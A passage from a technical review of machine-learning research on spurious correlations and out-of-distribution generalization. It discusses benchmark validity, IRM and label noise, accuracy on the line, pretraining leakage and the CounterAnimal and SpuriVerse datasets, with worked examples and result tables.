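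$K$ depends on the model by design, since a network that is given only grey images cannot use colour. Within one type of network, $K$ is fairly robust. Values computed with other learning rates and batch sizes correlated at more than 0.9 with the originals, and replacing the reweighted network with group DRO gave a correlation of 0.97. But group DRO also works by shifting weight between groups, so this check does not address the limitation that $K$ captures only the difficulty that reweighting can remove. In the version of Waterbirds where every bird is on its usual background, there are no exceptions to give more weight to, so $K$ should be close to zero even though the background misleads the network badly.

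### Choosing a method for a new dataset

Bell and colleagues suggest that someone with a new dataset should compute its $K$, find the valid benchmark with the closest value, and use the method that did best there. They compared this with using the method that has the highest average, either over all benchmarks (group DRO) or over only the valid ones (ReSample, which draws examples from all groups equally often).

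The choice based on the closest benchmark was at least as good as both group DRO and ReSample on five of eight datasets, including one tie, but it lost almost eight points to ReSample on MetaShift. Worst-group accuracy averaged over the eight datasets was 71.5% for group DRO, 72.3% for ReSample and 71.8% for the closest-benchmark choice, so always using ReSample was slightly better than matching by $K$.

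One of the eight was Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world. Image classifiers do worse on pictures from non-Western regions, so it resembles a real problem more than Waterbirds does. With 42 types of object as classes and regions as groups, group DRO scored 58.7% and ReSample 58.8%. Focal loss, which gives more weight to examples that the network predicts badly, scored 59.3%. It had been selected because it did best on NICO++, the benchmark closest to Dollar Street. This is the order Bell and colleagues hoped for, but the scores span only 0.6 points, and one image in one run may have decided first place on NICO++.

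They also found a low $K$ for Dollar Street and ask whether methods for spurious correlations are the right remedy there. This may be the most useful application of $K$, because two training runs are enough to show whether reweighting helps. Calculating $K$ still requires group labels and a labelled test group from the target data. Someone who has those could also try several methods directly on the target data, which would take more computing but would not require a benchmark to choose between them.

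*OOD-Chameleon* (2024) replaces the single number with a trained selector that uses several properties of a dataset to predict which methods will do well on it. The selector too depends on labels for the spurious feature. It handles only two classes and features with two values, and the paper leaves tests on real-world tasks to later work.

### Comparisons from 2026

Researchers still use much the same benchmarks. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) tests on Colored MNIST, Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. All four meet the three requirements, although Bell and colleagues reject CelebA because it reduces gender to two values assigned by annotators. But all four have a $K$ of at least 0.8, so success on them is weak evidence about performance on data like Dollar Street. Method rankings also still vary between these benchmarks.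 In *SAGE*, DFR is three points ahead of group DRO on Waterbirds (92.9% against 89.9%) and 0.6 points behind on CelebA, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared DFR and group DRO with three methods that use explanations of a network's decisions. The test conditions were closer to medical practice, with little data and a very strong spurious link that was also present in the validation set. The most consistent method was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds training images altered just enough to change the network's answer. Bender helped invent this method, so an independent team should repeat the comparison. It was the only one of the five that needed no group labels. Delzer and Bender ran the other four once with the true labels and once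 with labels from an automated tool, which had trouble with complex features and very small groups. The validation sets contained so few examples from the rare groups that choosing settings became unreliable for many methods.

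## Whether natural data contain the shift that these tasks build in

Replacing the artificial parts of a designed task one at a time can show how much a method's success depends on them. Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t*, did this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis).

### From single letters to real sentences

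The simplest version by Dranker and colleagues recreates Colored MNIST with letters. Premise and hypothesis are each "a" or "b", and the premise implies the hypothesis if the two match. They flipped about a quarter of the training labels, then appended a "c" or "d" that agreed with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the test, they flipped no labels, and the extra letter always indicated the wrong one. ERM scored 85.3% in training and 0.0% in the test, while IRM scored 75.4% and 100.0%.

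The next version uses real sentence pairs from SNLI, a collection in which each pair has a premise and a hypothesis that follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. Dranker and colleagues put an artificial marker for one of these three labels in front of each hypothesis. The marker matched the true label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. They trained one copy of BERT, a pretrained language model, with ERM, one with IRM and a third on data without markers. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

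| Marker matches the label | 80% | 33% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.5 | 85.2 | 79.2 |
| IRM | 92.3 | 87.2 | 83.5 |
| Trained without markers | 90.0 | 89.3 | 88.9 |

When the marker is always wrong, IRM beats ERM by 4.3 points, compared with 100 points in the letter task. The lead is smaller mainly because ERM does much better. A model that uses the meaning of the sentences is right about 90% of the time, while the marker is right 80% of the time in the pooled training data. In the letter task, the flipped labels made the shortcut the better predictor, as in Colored MNIST. IRM also relies on the marker to some extent, since it scores 5.4 points below the model given no markers.

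The last version uses cues that the sentence writers left in the text. In SNLI, a hypothesis with a negation often contradicts its premise, so a model can predict the label from the hypothesis alone. In MNLI, a similar collection, sentences that share many words often imply one another. To vary the strength of such a cue, Dranker and colleagues trained a separate model that received only the cue. They sorted the examples by whether this model's prediction was right, wrong or uncertain, and mixed them into environments where the cue was right in 70% and 90% of the examples that contained it. The table shows accuracy for the hypothesis cue and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for the overlap cue.

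| | Cue right | Cue uninformative | Cue wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis cue, ERM | 97.4 | 84.5 | 62.6 |
| Hypothesis cue, IRM | 91.4 | 82.6 | 65.1 |
| Overlap cue, ERM | 96.7 | 85.2 | 62.7 |
| Overlap cue, IRM | 95.4 | 83.8 | 64.1 |

IRM gains 2.5 and 1.5 points where the cue is wrong and loses accuracy everywhere else. The 1.5-point gain is well within the variation between IRM's training runs, which had a standard deviation of 3.9. The cue does not explain all of the drop to about 63%, at least in SNLI, where human annotators also agreed less often on the examples with a misleading hypothesis.

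The sentences and cues here are natural, but the experimenters still created the shift by sorting the examples so that the cue is always wrong in the test set. Other researchers had built two more test sets, and IRM did no better than ERM on one and worse on the other. Dranker and colleagues suspect that these sets contain different cues from the ones they varied across environments.

IRM did best relative to ERM when most examples contained the cue, the cue was strong and the training set was large. With the overlap cue, it beat ERM only on the largest training set tested. With less data, some runs fell to near-chance accuracy, apparently because IRM had learned a useless rule that satisfies its penalty.

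### What label noise contributes

The flipped labels account for much of the difference between the letters and the sentences. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, studied this effect on its own. They consider linear classifiers with more inputs than training examples, which can memorise any example they would otherwise get wrong. Let $n$ be the number of examples, $\gamma$ the share in which the spurious feature indicates the true label, and $\eta$ the share of labels that someone then flips at random. A classifier that uses only the invariant feature has to memorise the $\eta n$ flipped examples. One that uses only the spurious feature has to memorise every example where that feature disagrees with the final label. The difference is

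$$n\,[\gamma\eta + (1-\gamma)(1-\eta)] - n\,\eta = n\,(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$$

With 1,000 examples and $\gamma = 0.99$, the invariant classifier memorises nothing and the spurious one memorises 10 examples if all labels are correct. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, they memorise 250 and 255. The noise therefore halves the number of extra examples the spurious classifier has to memorise, from 10 to 5. Gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest weights, so noise makes it more likely to produce a classifier that relies on the spurious feature. This effect adds to the geometric skew that Nagarajan and colleagues described for clean labels.

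The IRMv1 penalty happens to counteract memorisation. With a large weight, it discourages very confident outputs, which the model needs to memorise wrong labels. On coloured digits with almost no label noise, Qiao and Low found ERM competitive with IRM and V-REx. As they added noise, ERM's accuracy fell much faster.

They then flipped 10% of the training labels in Waterbirds and CelebA. For one set of experiments, they divided each dataset into two environments, one with twice as many exceptions (such as waterbirds on land) as the other. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

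| | Waterbirds, clean | Waterbirds, 10% flipped | CelebA, clean | CelebA, 10% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 81.5 | 64.6 | 71.7 | 65.4 |
| IRM | 78.5 | 63.3 | 75.4 | 62.4 |
| V-REx | 78.3 | 66.6 | 73.9 | 69.9 |

With noisy labels, IRM did worse than ERM on both datasets, whereas it did better on coloured digits. V-REx did better than ERM here, but scored two to three points below it on the noisy data when Qiao and Low treated each of the four groups as its own environment. On four datasets whose environments differ in style or place, IRM and V-REx rarely matched ERM. Qiao and Low count Waterbirds as real-world data, although its images are collages.

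They suggest several reasons. Pretrained networks need few training steps, which leaves little time to memorise wrong labels. The spurious feature may also be hard to learn. In CelebA, gender may be harder to recognise than blond hair, whereas in Colored MNIST, colour is far easier to learn than the shape of a digit. The strength of the spurious link also differs by less than 2 percentage points between their two environments, compared with 10 in Colored MNIST. In the linear model of Zhou and colleagues, a difference one fifth as large requires about 25 times as many examples, so the environments may have been too similar for a comparison to help.

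### Measuring the shift in a dataset

Ye, Li and colleagues offered a more general explanation for such results, which is that many natural benchmarks contain the wrong kind of shift. To estimate correlation shift and diversity shift in a dataset, they train a network to tell whether an example, an image with its label, comes from the training or the test environment. The network can do this only by extracting features whose distribution, or whose relation to the label, differs between the two. Ye and colleagues then estimate how often each value of these features occurs in each environment. Values that are practically absent from one environment count towards diversity shift, and the rest towards correlation shift.

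They checked the procedure on coloured digits, for which the true shift can be calculated. One colour marked a class 10% of the time in training and 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% or 10% of the time in the test. Their formula gives correlation shifts of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 for these cases. The estimates were 0.67, 0.48, 0.34, 0.18 and 0.00, which are up to a fifth too low but in the right order. Turning the test digits blue, a colour absent from training, gave a diversity shift of 0.93.

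Most datasets had almost entirely one kind of shift. PACS, OfficeHome (pictures of everyday objects in several styles) and Camelyon17 (tissue slides from different hospitals) have mainly diversity shift, like Terra Incognita. NICO, a smaller forerunner of NICO++, and a modified version of CelebA have mainly correlation shift, like Colored MNIST. The diversity-shift group includes much of DomainBed, where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no method clearly beat ERM.

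Ye and colleagues compared 15 methods with ERM on four datasets with diversity shift and three with correlation shift. A method gained a point for each dataset where its accuracy was more than one standard error above ERM's, and lost a point for each where it was more than one standard error below. RSC and MMD scored highest on diversity shift, with +2 each, and V-REx and group DRO scored highest on correlation shift, with +1 each. No method had a positive score on both kinds of shift.

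This scoring rule exaggerates small differences. If a method were exactly as good as ERM and its results varied as much, it would still gain or lose a point about half the time. Roughly one such method in seven would reach +2 or more over four datasets, so two out of 15 is about what luck would produce. The accuracies on the side with correlation shift are more informative:

| | ERM | IRM | V-REx | Group DRO |
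|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 29.9 | 60.2 | 56.3 | 32.5 |
| CelebA | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.3 | 87.5 |
| NICO | 72.1 | 73.3 | 71.5 | 71.0 |

V-REx and group DRO each earned their single point on Colored MNIST. Without that dataset, none of the 15 methods has a positive score. IRM's 30-point advantage also disappears on photographs with the right kind of shift, so a mismatch between the methods and the kind of shift cannot be the whole explanation. Ye and colleagues conclude that current methods are still vulnerable to spurious correlations. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) proposes adding synthetic shifts to clinical datasets because of the same gap between "the contrived Colored MNIST dataset" and real data.

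### Accuracy on the line

A pattern across models gives another reason to doubt that harmful spurious features are common. Suppose one trains many models and plots each model's accuracy on new data from the training distribution against its accuracy on shifted data. On many benchmarks, the points lie close to a rising line, which researchers call *accuracy on the line*. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, take the definition from Miller and colleagues (2021). For some number $a$ and a small $\epsilon$, every model $f$ satisfies

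$$\big|\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)) - a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f))\,\big| \le \epsilon$$

ID means "in distribution". $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The line rises if $a$ is positive.

A harmful spurious feature should make accuracy under shift fall as accuracy on the training distribution rises. On Colored MNIST, for example, the more a model relies on colour, the better it does on the training distribution and the worse it does when the correlation between colour and label is reversed. On natural benchmarks the two accuracies usually rise together, so many researchers have inferred that such features are rare in practice.

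Even if the benchmarks are sound, this inference can fail, because the line compares models with one another and shows harm only if some rely on the spurious feature more than others. Suppose that every network loses 20 points when the usual background is missing. A network with 95% accuracy in training then falls to 75%, and one with 85% falls to 65%. The results still lie on a rising straight line, although both networks rely on the background. The pattern therefore depends on which models are tested, and Salaudeen and colleagues cite earlier work that found other patterns on some real datasets by testing a more diverse set of models.

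### When a shift exposes a shortcut

Salaudeen, Koyejo and two others gave a different reply in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*. They argue that most benchmarks do not change spurious correlations in a way that harms models that rely on them, and so cannot show the benefit of removing such correlations. According to a related workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a test is reliable only if correlations between the label and features that do not cause it reverse in the test data or become weak enough relative to the noise.

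A small example shows how weak is weak enough. Let the label be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. An invariant feature averages $+1$ or $-1$ along with the label, and a spurious one averages $+2$ or $-2$ in training. Both have a variance of 1. The best rule in training adds the invariant feature to twice the spurious one and answers by the sign. If the spurious average becomes $m$ times the label at test, this rule's accuracy is

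$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1 + 2m}{\sqrt{5}}\right)$$

| Spurious average at test, $m$ | 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that uses both features (%) | 98.7 | 91.0 | 67.3 | 9.0 |
| Invariant rule (%) | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |

At $m = 1$, the spurious link has lost half its strength, but using it still improves test accuracy. A benchmark with this shift would rank a method that found the invariant rule below ERM. The invariant rule and ERM's rule are equally accurate at about $m = 0.62$, and relying on the spurious feature is worse only below that value. In that range, among models that lie between the two rules, the ones that do best in training do worse in the test, so the condition conflicts with accuracy on the line.

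Salaudeen and Koyejo's team checked datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection of benchmarks with shifts between hospitals, users and places. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), many of the image datasets showed accuracy on the line, which makes them misspecified by this standard. The team found that spurious correlations were a concern in Civil Comments. Colored MNIST passes by construction when the test environment is the reversed one. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) also questions natural test sets, by comparing question-answering scores with shortcuts that earlier work had documented in the same models.

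Recommending only benchmarks where ordinary training fails is not circular if the aim is to compare methods. A test of resistance to a spurious feature has to penalise reliance on that feature, but choosing such a test does not decide which method will do well. On the hard Spawrious tasks, for example, ERM did badly and IRM did hardly better.

Using the chosen benchmarks to argue that harmful shifts are common is circular, because the selection favoured such shifts. The rejected datasets are more informative on that question. They contain real changes of hospital, camera site or style, and on many of them classifiers did better when they used every cue in the training data. They can't show how common harmful shifts are either, since nobody drew them at random from the situations in which people use classifiers. But they are evidence against the idea that a change of environment usually reverses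 a strong cue.

The line is also an imperfect way to filter tests. It could exclude a good test because all the models tried rely on the background to the same degree, or include a useless one because its labels are so noisy, or its images so hard, that accuracy in training doesn't predict accuracy on the shifted data.

### Failures inside a rising line

A model with a better average score can also do worse on an important part of the test data. Stanford HAI describes a 2019 study of a model trained to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many of the patients already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model learned to look for the tube. Suppose that 80% of the X-rays of collapsed lungs in a new hospital show a tube. A network that detects 99% of these cases and 50% of the others finds 89% overall. A network that ignores tubes and detects 80% of both kinds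 looks worse in both the old hospital and the new one, but it detects more of the collapsed lungs in untreated patients, who still need the diagnosis.

Salaudeen and colleagues built a method called OODSelect to search for such subsets without knowing in advance what the examples have in common. They train hundreds or thousands of models on the same data and record which test examples each model classifies correctly. For a chosen subset size $S$, they then look for the selection $\mathbf{s}$ that solves

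$$\min_{\mathbf{s}}\ \text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\ \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}^{\mathbf{s}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j s_j = S$$

Here $s_j$ is 1 if the subset includes example $j$ and 0 otherwise, and the correlation is computed across models. Checking every subset would take far too long, so the search lets each $s_j$ take any value between 0 and 1, adds a penalty for missing the target size, and uses gradient descent. The table shows the largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

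| Dataset | Test examples | Largest reversed subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Civil Comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

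On the chest X-rays, the correlation is 0.86 over the whole test set and −0.60 in the subset of 55,000. On Terra Incognita, it is 0.89 over all images and −0.77 in a subset of 1,000. The subset found by the search includes partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, but not daylight pictures of bobcats in the middle of the frame.

A large reversed subset may consist mostly of images that every model classifies correctly. Adding such an image raises all the models' accuracies on the subset in the same way and leaves the correlation practically unchanged, so these sizes do not measure how many images better models do worse on. The correlation also shows only the direction of the relationship, so the better models in a reversed subset may be worse by twenty points or by half a point.

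### Could the search create the reversal?

A search through thousands of examples for a negative correlation may find one by chance. Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by using one set of models to choose the subset and another to measure its correlation, since a chance correlation in the first set should not recur in the second. On the chest X-rays, they also drew the two sets from different families of network, such as ResNets and vision transformers. The correlation became weaker but stayed negative. Rank correlations, which outliers affect less, gave similar results, and subsets of different sizes overlapped more than random subsets would.

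Other ways of choosing examples did not produce the reversal. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, and the images that looked least like the training data often had a positive one. The reversal is therefore unlikely to be due to luck, and choosing hard or unusual examples does not fully explain it.

Wrong labels can make better networks score lower on part of the test data, even without a shift. Suppose the digits of Colored MNIST are left grey, a quarter of the labels are flipped, and the test data come from the training distribution. A network that correctly classifies a share $q$ of the digits as 0–4 or 5–9 then scores $25 + 50q$ per cent overall, but $100(1 - q)$ per cent on the flipped quarter, so the two scores are negatively correlated. The correlation stays negative until almost as many correctly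 labelled images are added to the flipped ones, which brings the subset close to half of the test set. These data contain no spurious feature, yet new networks from any family would show the same reversal, so testing them does not rule out wrong labels. Nor does ranking examples by how often models get them wrong, because this mixes mislabelled images with ones that are merely hard. Running OODSelect on held-out data from the training environments would show how much reversal arises without a shift.

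One of Salaudeen and colleagues' results counts against this explanation. If wrong labels caused the reversal, better models should do worse on these images whatever data they had learned from. But when they tested image-text models that had not been trained specifically for these tasks, the weakest correlations on the OODSelect subsets were still positive, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. This argument is fairly strong for everyday photographs but weaker for X-rays and tissue slides, where a general-purpose model may hardly recognise disease and its score may mostly reflect how often it gives each answer.

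It would also help to know what the selected examples have in common. The subset of chest X-rays differs from the full test set in sex, race and the presence of support devices such as tubes, which fits the shortcut explanation. But with 55,000 images, even small differences are statistically significant. Salaudeen and colleagues also report that 39% of the subset has no finding and 68% has a certain type of pleural condition. These shares add up to more than 100%, so they probably refer to different sets of images. For the photographs, the researchers had language models propose descriptions. One suggestion for PACS was "extreme weather conditions", although all its test images are sketches. The researchers concede that the approach is not yet reliable.

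Salaudeen and colleagues also discuss the view that a correlation which holds in aggregate is not spurious. By the definitions used here, that depends on what counts as an environment. If only whole hospitals count, a chest tube can qualify as an invariant feature even though a model that relies on it misses untreated patients. If any hand-picked set of images counts, no imperfect feature is invariant, because one can always collect the cases where it misleads. Even a digit's shape misleads on the quarter of images whose labels were flipped. A reasonable compromise is to count groups that someone can describe in advance and expects to encounter, such as patients without a tube.

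MIT IMES's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* suggests that a hospital can improve its model by using a subset of data on which the model does badly. To find such a subset with OODSelect, the hospital would need its own labelled images and hundreds of trained models. For the tissue slides, the correlation took at least 610 models to stabilise. If doctors already suspect that a model relies on chest tubes, they can test it on a few hundred labelled X-rays without chest tubes.

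## Testing models that were pretrained on web-scale data

In the cows-and-camels thought experiment, the network learns only from the training environments, but most of the experiments with photographs described so far began with a network already trained on ImageNet. CLIP models learn to match pictures with their captions, using hundreds of millions of images collected from the web.

If the pretraining images include cows on beaches, a test photo of a cow on a beach is no longer new to the model, even if the benchmark's training set contains none. The model may also already represent the animal and the ground as separate features. Example 2 of the unit tests became easy once the animal and the background were on the same scale, and pretraining may do something similar for photographs. ERM on top of the pretrained features could then pass the test, and a good score would reflect the pretraining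 more than the method. This may partly explain why ERM's scores on Spawrious have risen since 2023.

A model can also learn a shortcut during pretraining. CLIP can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with a short text for each class. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of the waterbirds shown on water in the Waterbirds dataset, but only 70.1% of those shown on land. It had not been trained on the Waterbirds training set, so this weakness must have come from pretraining.

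Near-copies of test images in the pretraining data seem to have little effect on accuracy. For *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), researchers removed images from a web collection until the rest resembled the test images no more closely than ImageNet's training images do. CLIP's accuracy on a test set of sketches fell by 11.08% of its original value, and it fell by less on the other five test sets. But a photo of a different cow on a different beach is not a near-copy, so a model could still learn from such photos that cows sometimes stand on sand.

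### Leakage through ImageNet

In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024), Yu, Zhang and colleagues examined how much of a benchmark score comes from pretraining. They further trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet's images and labels, by ERM in two ways. *Linear probing* changes only the last layer, so the network has to rely on its pretrained features. *Fine-tuning* changes the whole network and makes more use of the benchmark's training data. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

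| Test data | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome, average | 67.9 | 65.5 |
| VLCS, average | 76.0 | 77.1 |
| Terra Incognita, average | 37.6 | 48.1 |
| PACS, photographs | 97.7 | 97.4 |
| PACS, paintings | 71.8 | 86.1 |
| PACS, cartoons | 53.8 | 80.4 |
| PACS, sketches | 45.9 | 77.1 |

Learning more from the training environments did not help on OfficeHome or the PACS photographs. Within PACS, fine-tuning helped more when the test images were less like ImageNet. Yu and colleagues conclude that pretraining leaks information about the test data, and that a method can score well by preserving the pretrained features instead of generalising from the training environments.

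They recommend starting from random weights or from *self-supervised* pretraining, which uses images without labels. With self-supervised weights, fine-tuning beat linear probing throughout OfficeHome. This does not prove that self-supervised pretraining avoids the leak, since linear probing only measures how easily a last layer can use the pretrained features. With one self-supervised method, SimCLR-v2, linear probing reached 7.5% on OfficeHome and fine-tuning 53.8%, so weights that score poorly under linear probing may still help a lot.

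Yu and colleagues also recommend testing each trained model in several environments, because settings that happen to suit one test environment are less likely to suit three. On one half of NICO++, choosing settings by test accuracy gained 0.49 points with one test environment and 0.10 with three. Some reduction is inevitable, because a single choice for three environments cannot beat the best choice for each. Even the larger gain was small, far below IRM's on Colored MNIST.

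### How the rankings changed

Yu and colleagues reran ten methods under this protocol, using self-supervised weights from MoCo-v2 for a ResNet-50 and from MoCo-v3 for a vision transformer, a newer type of network. The table shows the rank of seven of the methods, with average accuracy over five datasets in brackets.

| | Old protocol | New, MoCo-v2 | New, MoCo-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 1 (72.9) | 1 (69.0) | 1 (73.8) |
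| CORAL | 2 (70.9) | 3 (67.8) | 3 (71.9) |
| Fishr | 3 (70.2) | 8 (65.4) | 6 (71.8) |
| ERM | 6 (69.6) | 6 (65.7) | 5 (71.8) |
| RSC | 7 (69.0) | 2 (67.9) | 2 (72.0) |
| IRM | 9 (67.5) | 7 (65.5) | 7 (71.6) |
| MMD | 10 (65.8) | 5 (65.9) | 10 (67.0) |

In the MoCo-v2 ranking, SWAD, which averages the network's weights over many training steps, stays first. RSC, which suppresses the features a network relies on most during training, rises from seventh to second, and Fishr falls behind ERM. The rank correlation between the old and new rankings is only 0.33.

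Some of these changes rest on tiny differences in score. With MoCo-v3, the methods ranked second to seventh are within 0.4 points of each other. Other things also changed besides the pretraining. The old scores come from several earlier publications, the new protocol uses fewer tuning attempts, and Yu and colleagues gave MMD a different range of settings because its training had stalled.

They also compared the rankings with one from networks trained from scratch. The rank correlation was 0.261 for supervised pretraining, 0.576 for MoCo-v2 and 0.600 for MoCo-v3, which is the order one would expect if self-supervised weights leak less. With ten methods, however, a correlation must reach about 0.65 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, so this evidence is suggestive at best. The comparison of linear probing with fine-tuning gives the protocol more support.

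Yu and colleagues' protocol is for comparing methods. They acknowledge that anyone who only wants the most accurate classifier should still use the strongest pretrained weights available.

### Planting a correlation or searching for one

In Waterbirds, Spawrious and Colored MNIST, the experimenter builds a correlation into the training data and can train several methods on the same data, so the result is evidence about a learning method.

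A company that wants to use a finished vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, does not control the training and usually can't count how often cows and grass appeared together in the training data. It has to search for correlations the model has already learned. The results are evidence about that model but not about the method that produced it, since nobody varied the method while keeping the data fixed.

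*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) combines the two designs to test pretrained features. Its training set shows each of two similar animals against only one background, and most of the test set swaps the backgrounds. The animal and the background predict the label equally well in training, so a classifier that passes the test must do so largely because of its pretraining. The benchmark therefore tests the influence of pretraining, which Yu and colleagues try to reduce.

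### CounterAnimal and its reference model

The photographs in that experiment come from CounterAnimal, a dataset introduced in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs* (2024). It covers 45 of ImageNet's animal classes. According to *SwordBench* (2026), the pictures come from iNaturalist, an app where people share observations of nature, and the dataset's makers removed poor and ambiguous ones by hand. They grouped each animal's photographs by background and kept two groups, a common one such as polar bears on snow and an uncommon one such as polar bears on grass. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) lists 7,408 common and 5,926 uncommon images.

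The makers chose the two groups by looking for backgrounds where switching from one to the other sharply reduced a CLIP model's accuracy. CLIP models with other architectures and training data also did worse on the uncommon groups. Classifiers trained on ImageNet lost less accuracy, and an earlier version of the paper, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, emphasised that these classifiers were more robust than CLIP.

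The choice of reference model weakens that comparison. Suppose that CLIP and an ImageNet classifier are equally robust. Across all possible pairs of backgrounds, their drops in accuracy both average zero, with the same variance and a correlation of 0.5. If someone keeps only pairs on which CLIP's accuracy drops by 20 points on average, the classifier's expected drop is only 10 points. The classifier then looks more robust because the pairs were chosen using CLIP's errors.

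The results for other CLIP models show that the weaknesses are not unique to the reference model. But this bias remains, because another CLIP model's errors are probably more similar to the reference model's than an ImageNet classifier's are. Repeating the comparison with groups chosen using an ImageNet classifier would show how much the choice of reference model matters.

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, 2023) searched an ImageNet classifier for spurious features and confirmed them with real images that contain the feature but not the object. *From What to How* (2025) uses 50 of these cases and others found by analysing CLIP, and reports that CLIP resists spurious correlations better than linear classifiers do. The ranking seems to depend on where the test cases come from, although the mixture of cases means that this result is not a clean reversal of CounterAnimal.

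*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that reliance on the background cannot fully explain the drop. Even with a method that separates the object from its background, the gap between common and uncommon pictures remained above five points for some CLIP models. In natural photographs, the animal's appearance can also change with the background. A ptarmigan, for example, is white in winter and brown in summer, so pictures of it on snow and on bare ground also show different plumage.

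*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) describes a more controlled alternative, which places each of 33 classes, including the Arabian camel, on every background in a fixed list. The choice of combinations therefore doesn't depend on any model's errors, but generated or edited images may have flaws.

### SpuriVerse

CounterAnimal's makers decided in advance to look at backgrounds. SpuriVerse starts from a model's mistakes and asks what caused them. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* describes the steps:

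1. Give GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures. It got 11,225 wrong.
2. Ask GPT-4o which errors could come from a spurious correlation and which feature was responsible. This left 1,717 questions, and human annotators accepted 194 of them.
3. For each question, generate ten pictures with the suspected feature and ten without it, keeping the right answer the same. If an umbrella made the model think that a sunny scene was rainy, all twenty pictures show sunshine and ten include an umbrella.
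4. Keep the question if the feature lowers accuracy by at least 30 percentage points for one or more of three models.

The final set has 124 correlations, each with its original question and ten generated pictures that contain the misleading feature. Step 4 is a useful but not strict check. If a feature had no effect and a model answered half of the questions correctly with and without it, the model would still show a drop of at least 30 points about 13% of the time. With three such models making independent errors, at least one would show that drop about 35% of the time. Since 64% of the candidates passed, chance can't explain most of the passes, but it may explain some.

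The team tested 15 models in 2025. The table shows accuracy in per cent for a selection of them.

| | Original questions | Generated pictures | Random questions from the same sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 37.9 | 42.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.9 | 42.4 | 77.6 |
| o4-mini | 33.1 | 51.5 | 82.0 |
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |
| Random guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

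The best score on the original questions, 37.9%, was below chance. A model can do worse than guessing because each question includes a wrong answer that models tend to choose. GPT-4o's 15.3% is low by construction, since it had already failed all of these questions. Its score on the new pictures is three times as high. The random questions are also an imperfect control, because they include easy ones that GPT-4o got right. A fairer control would be questions it got wrong for reasons unrelated to spurious features.

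GPT-4o improved from 16.1% to 41.9% on the original questions when the prompt included a warning about spurious features, with instructions to describe possible ones and then answer without them.

The team then fine-tuned two smaller models on some correlations and tested them on others, using five different splits of the data. The columns below show accuracy on original questions with unseen correlations and on ordinary questions.

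| Fine-tuned on | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, unseen | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary | Llama-3.2-11B, unseen | Llama-3.2-11B, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.2 | 81.2 | 41.6 | 73.4 |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4 | 79.8 | 48.8 | 71.2 |
| Original spurious questions | 45.6 | 81.4 | 59.2 | 66.5 |
| Generated spurious pictures | 78.4 | 67.2 | 80.0 | 56.8 |
| Both generated and ordinary | 64.8 | 74.5 | 71.2 | 64.7 |

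Practice with the question format does not explain the large gains, because fine-tuning on ordinary questions produced much smaller ones. The team suggests that the models learned a general skill of avoiding shortcuts and using the whole scene.

The loss of 14 to 17 points on ordinary questions suggests a less favourable explanation. The obvious cue points to a wrong answer in all the generated training pictures, so a model could learn to reject whatever answer the cue suggests. That would work on unseen correlations in the test, where the cue is also misleading, but fail on ordinary questions, where it is usually right. Pictures of umbrellas in the rain would help to distinguish the two explanations, because a model that looks at the whole scene should recognise the rain, while one that has learned to reject the answer an umbrella suggests may not.

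### Tests from 2026

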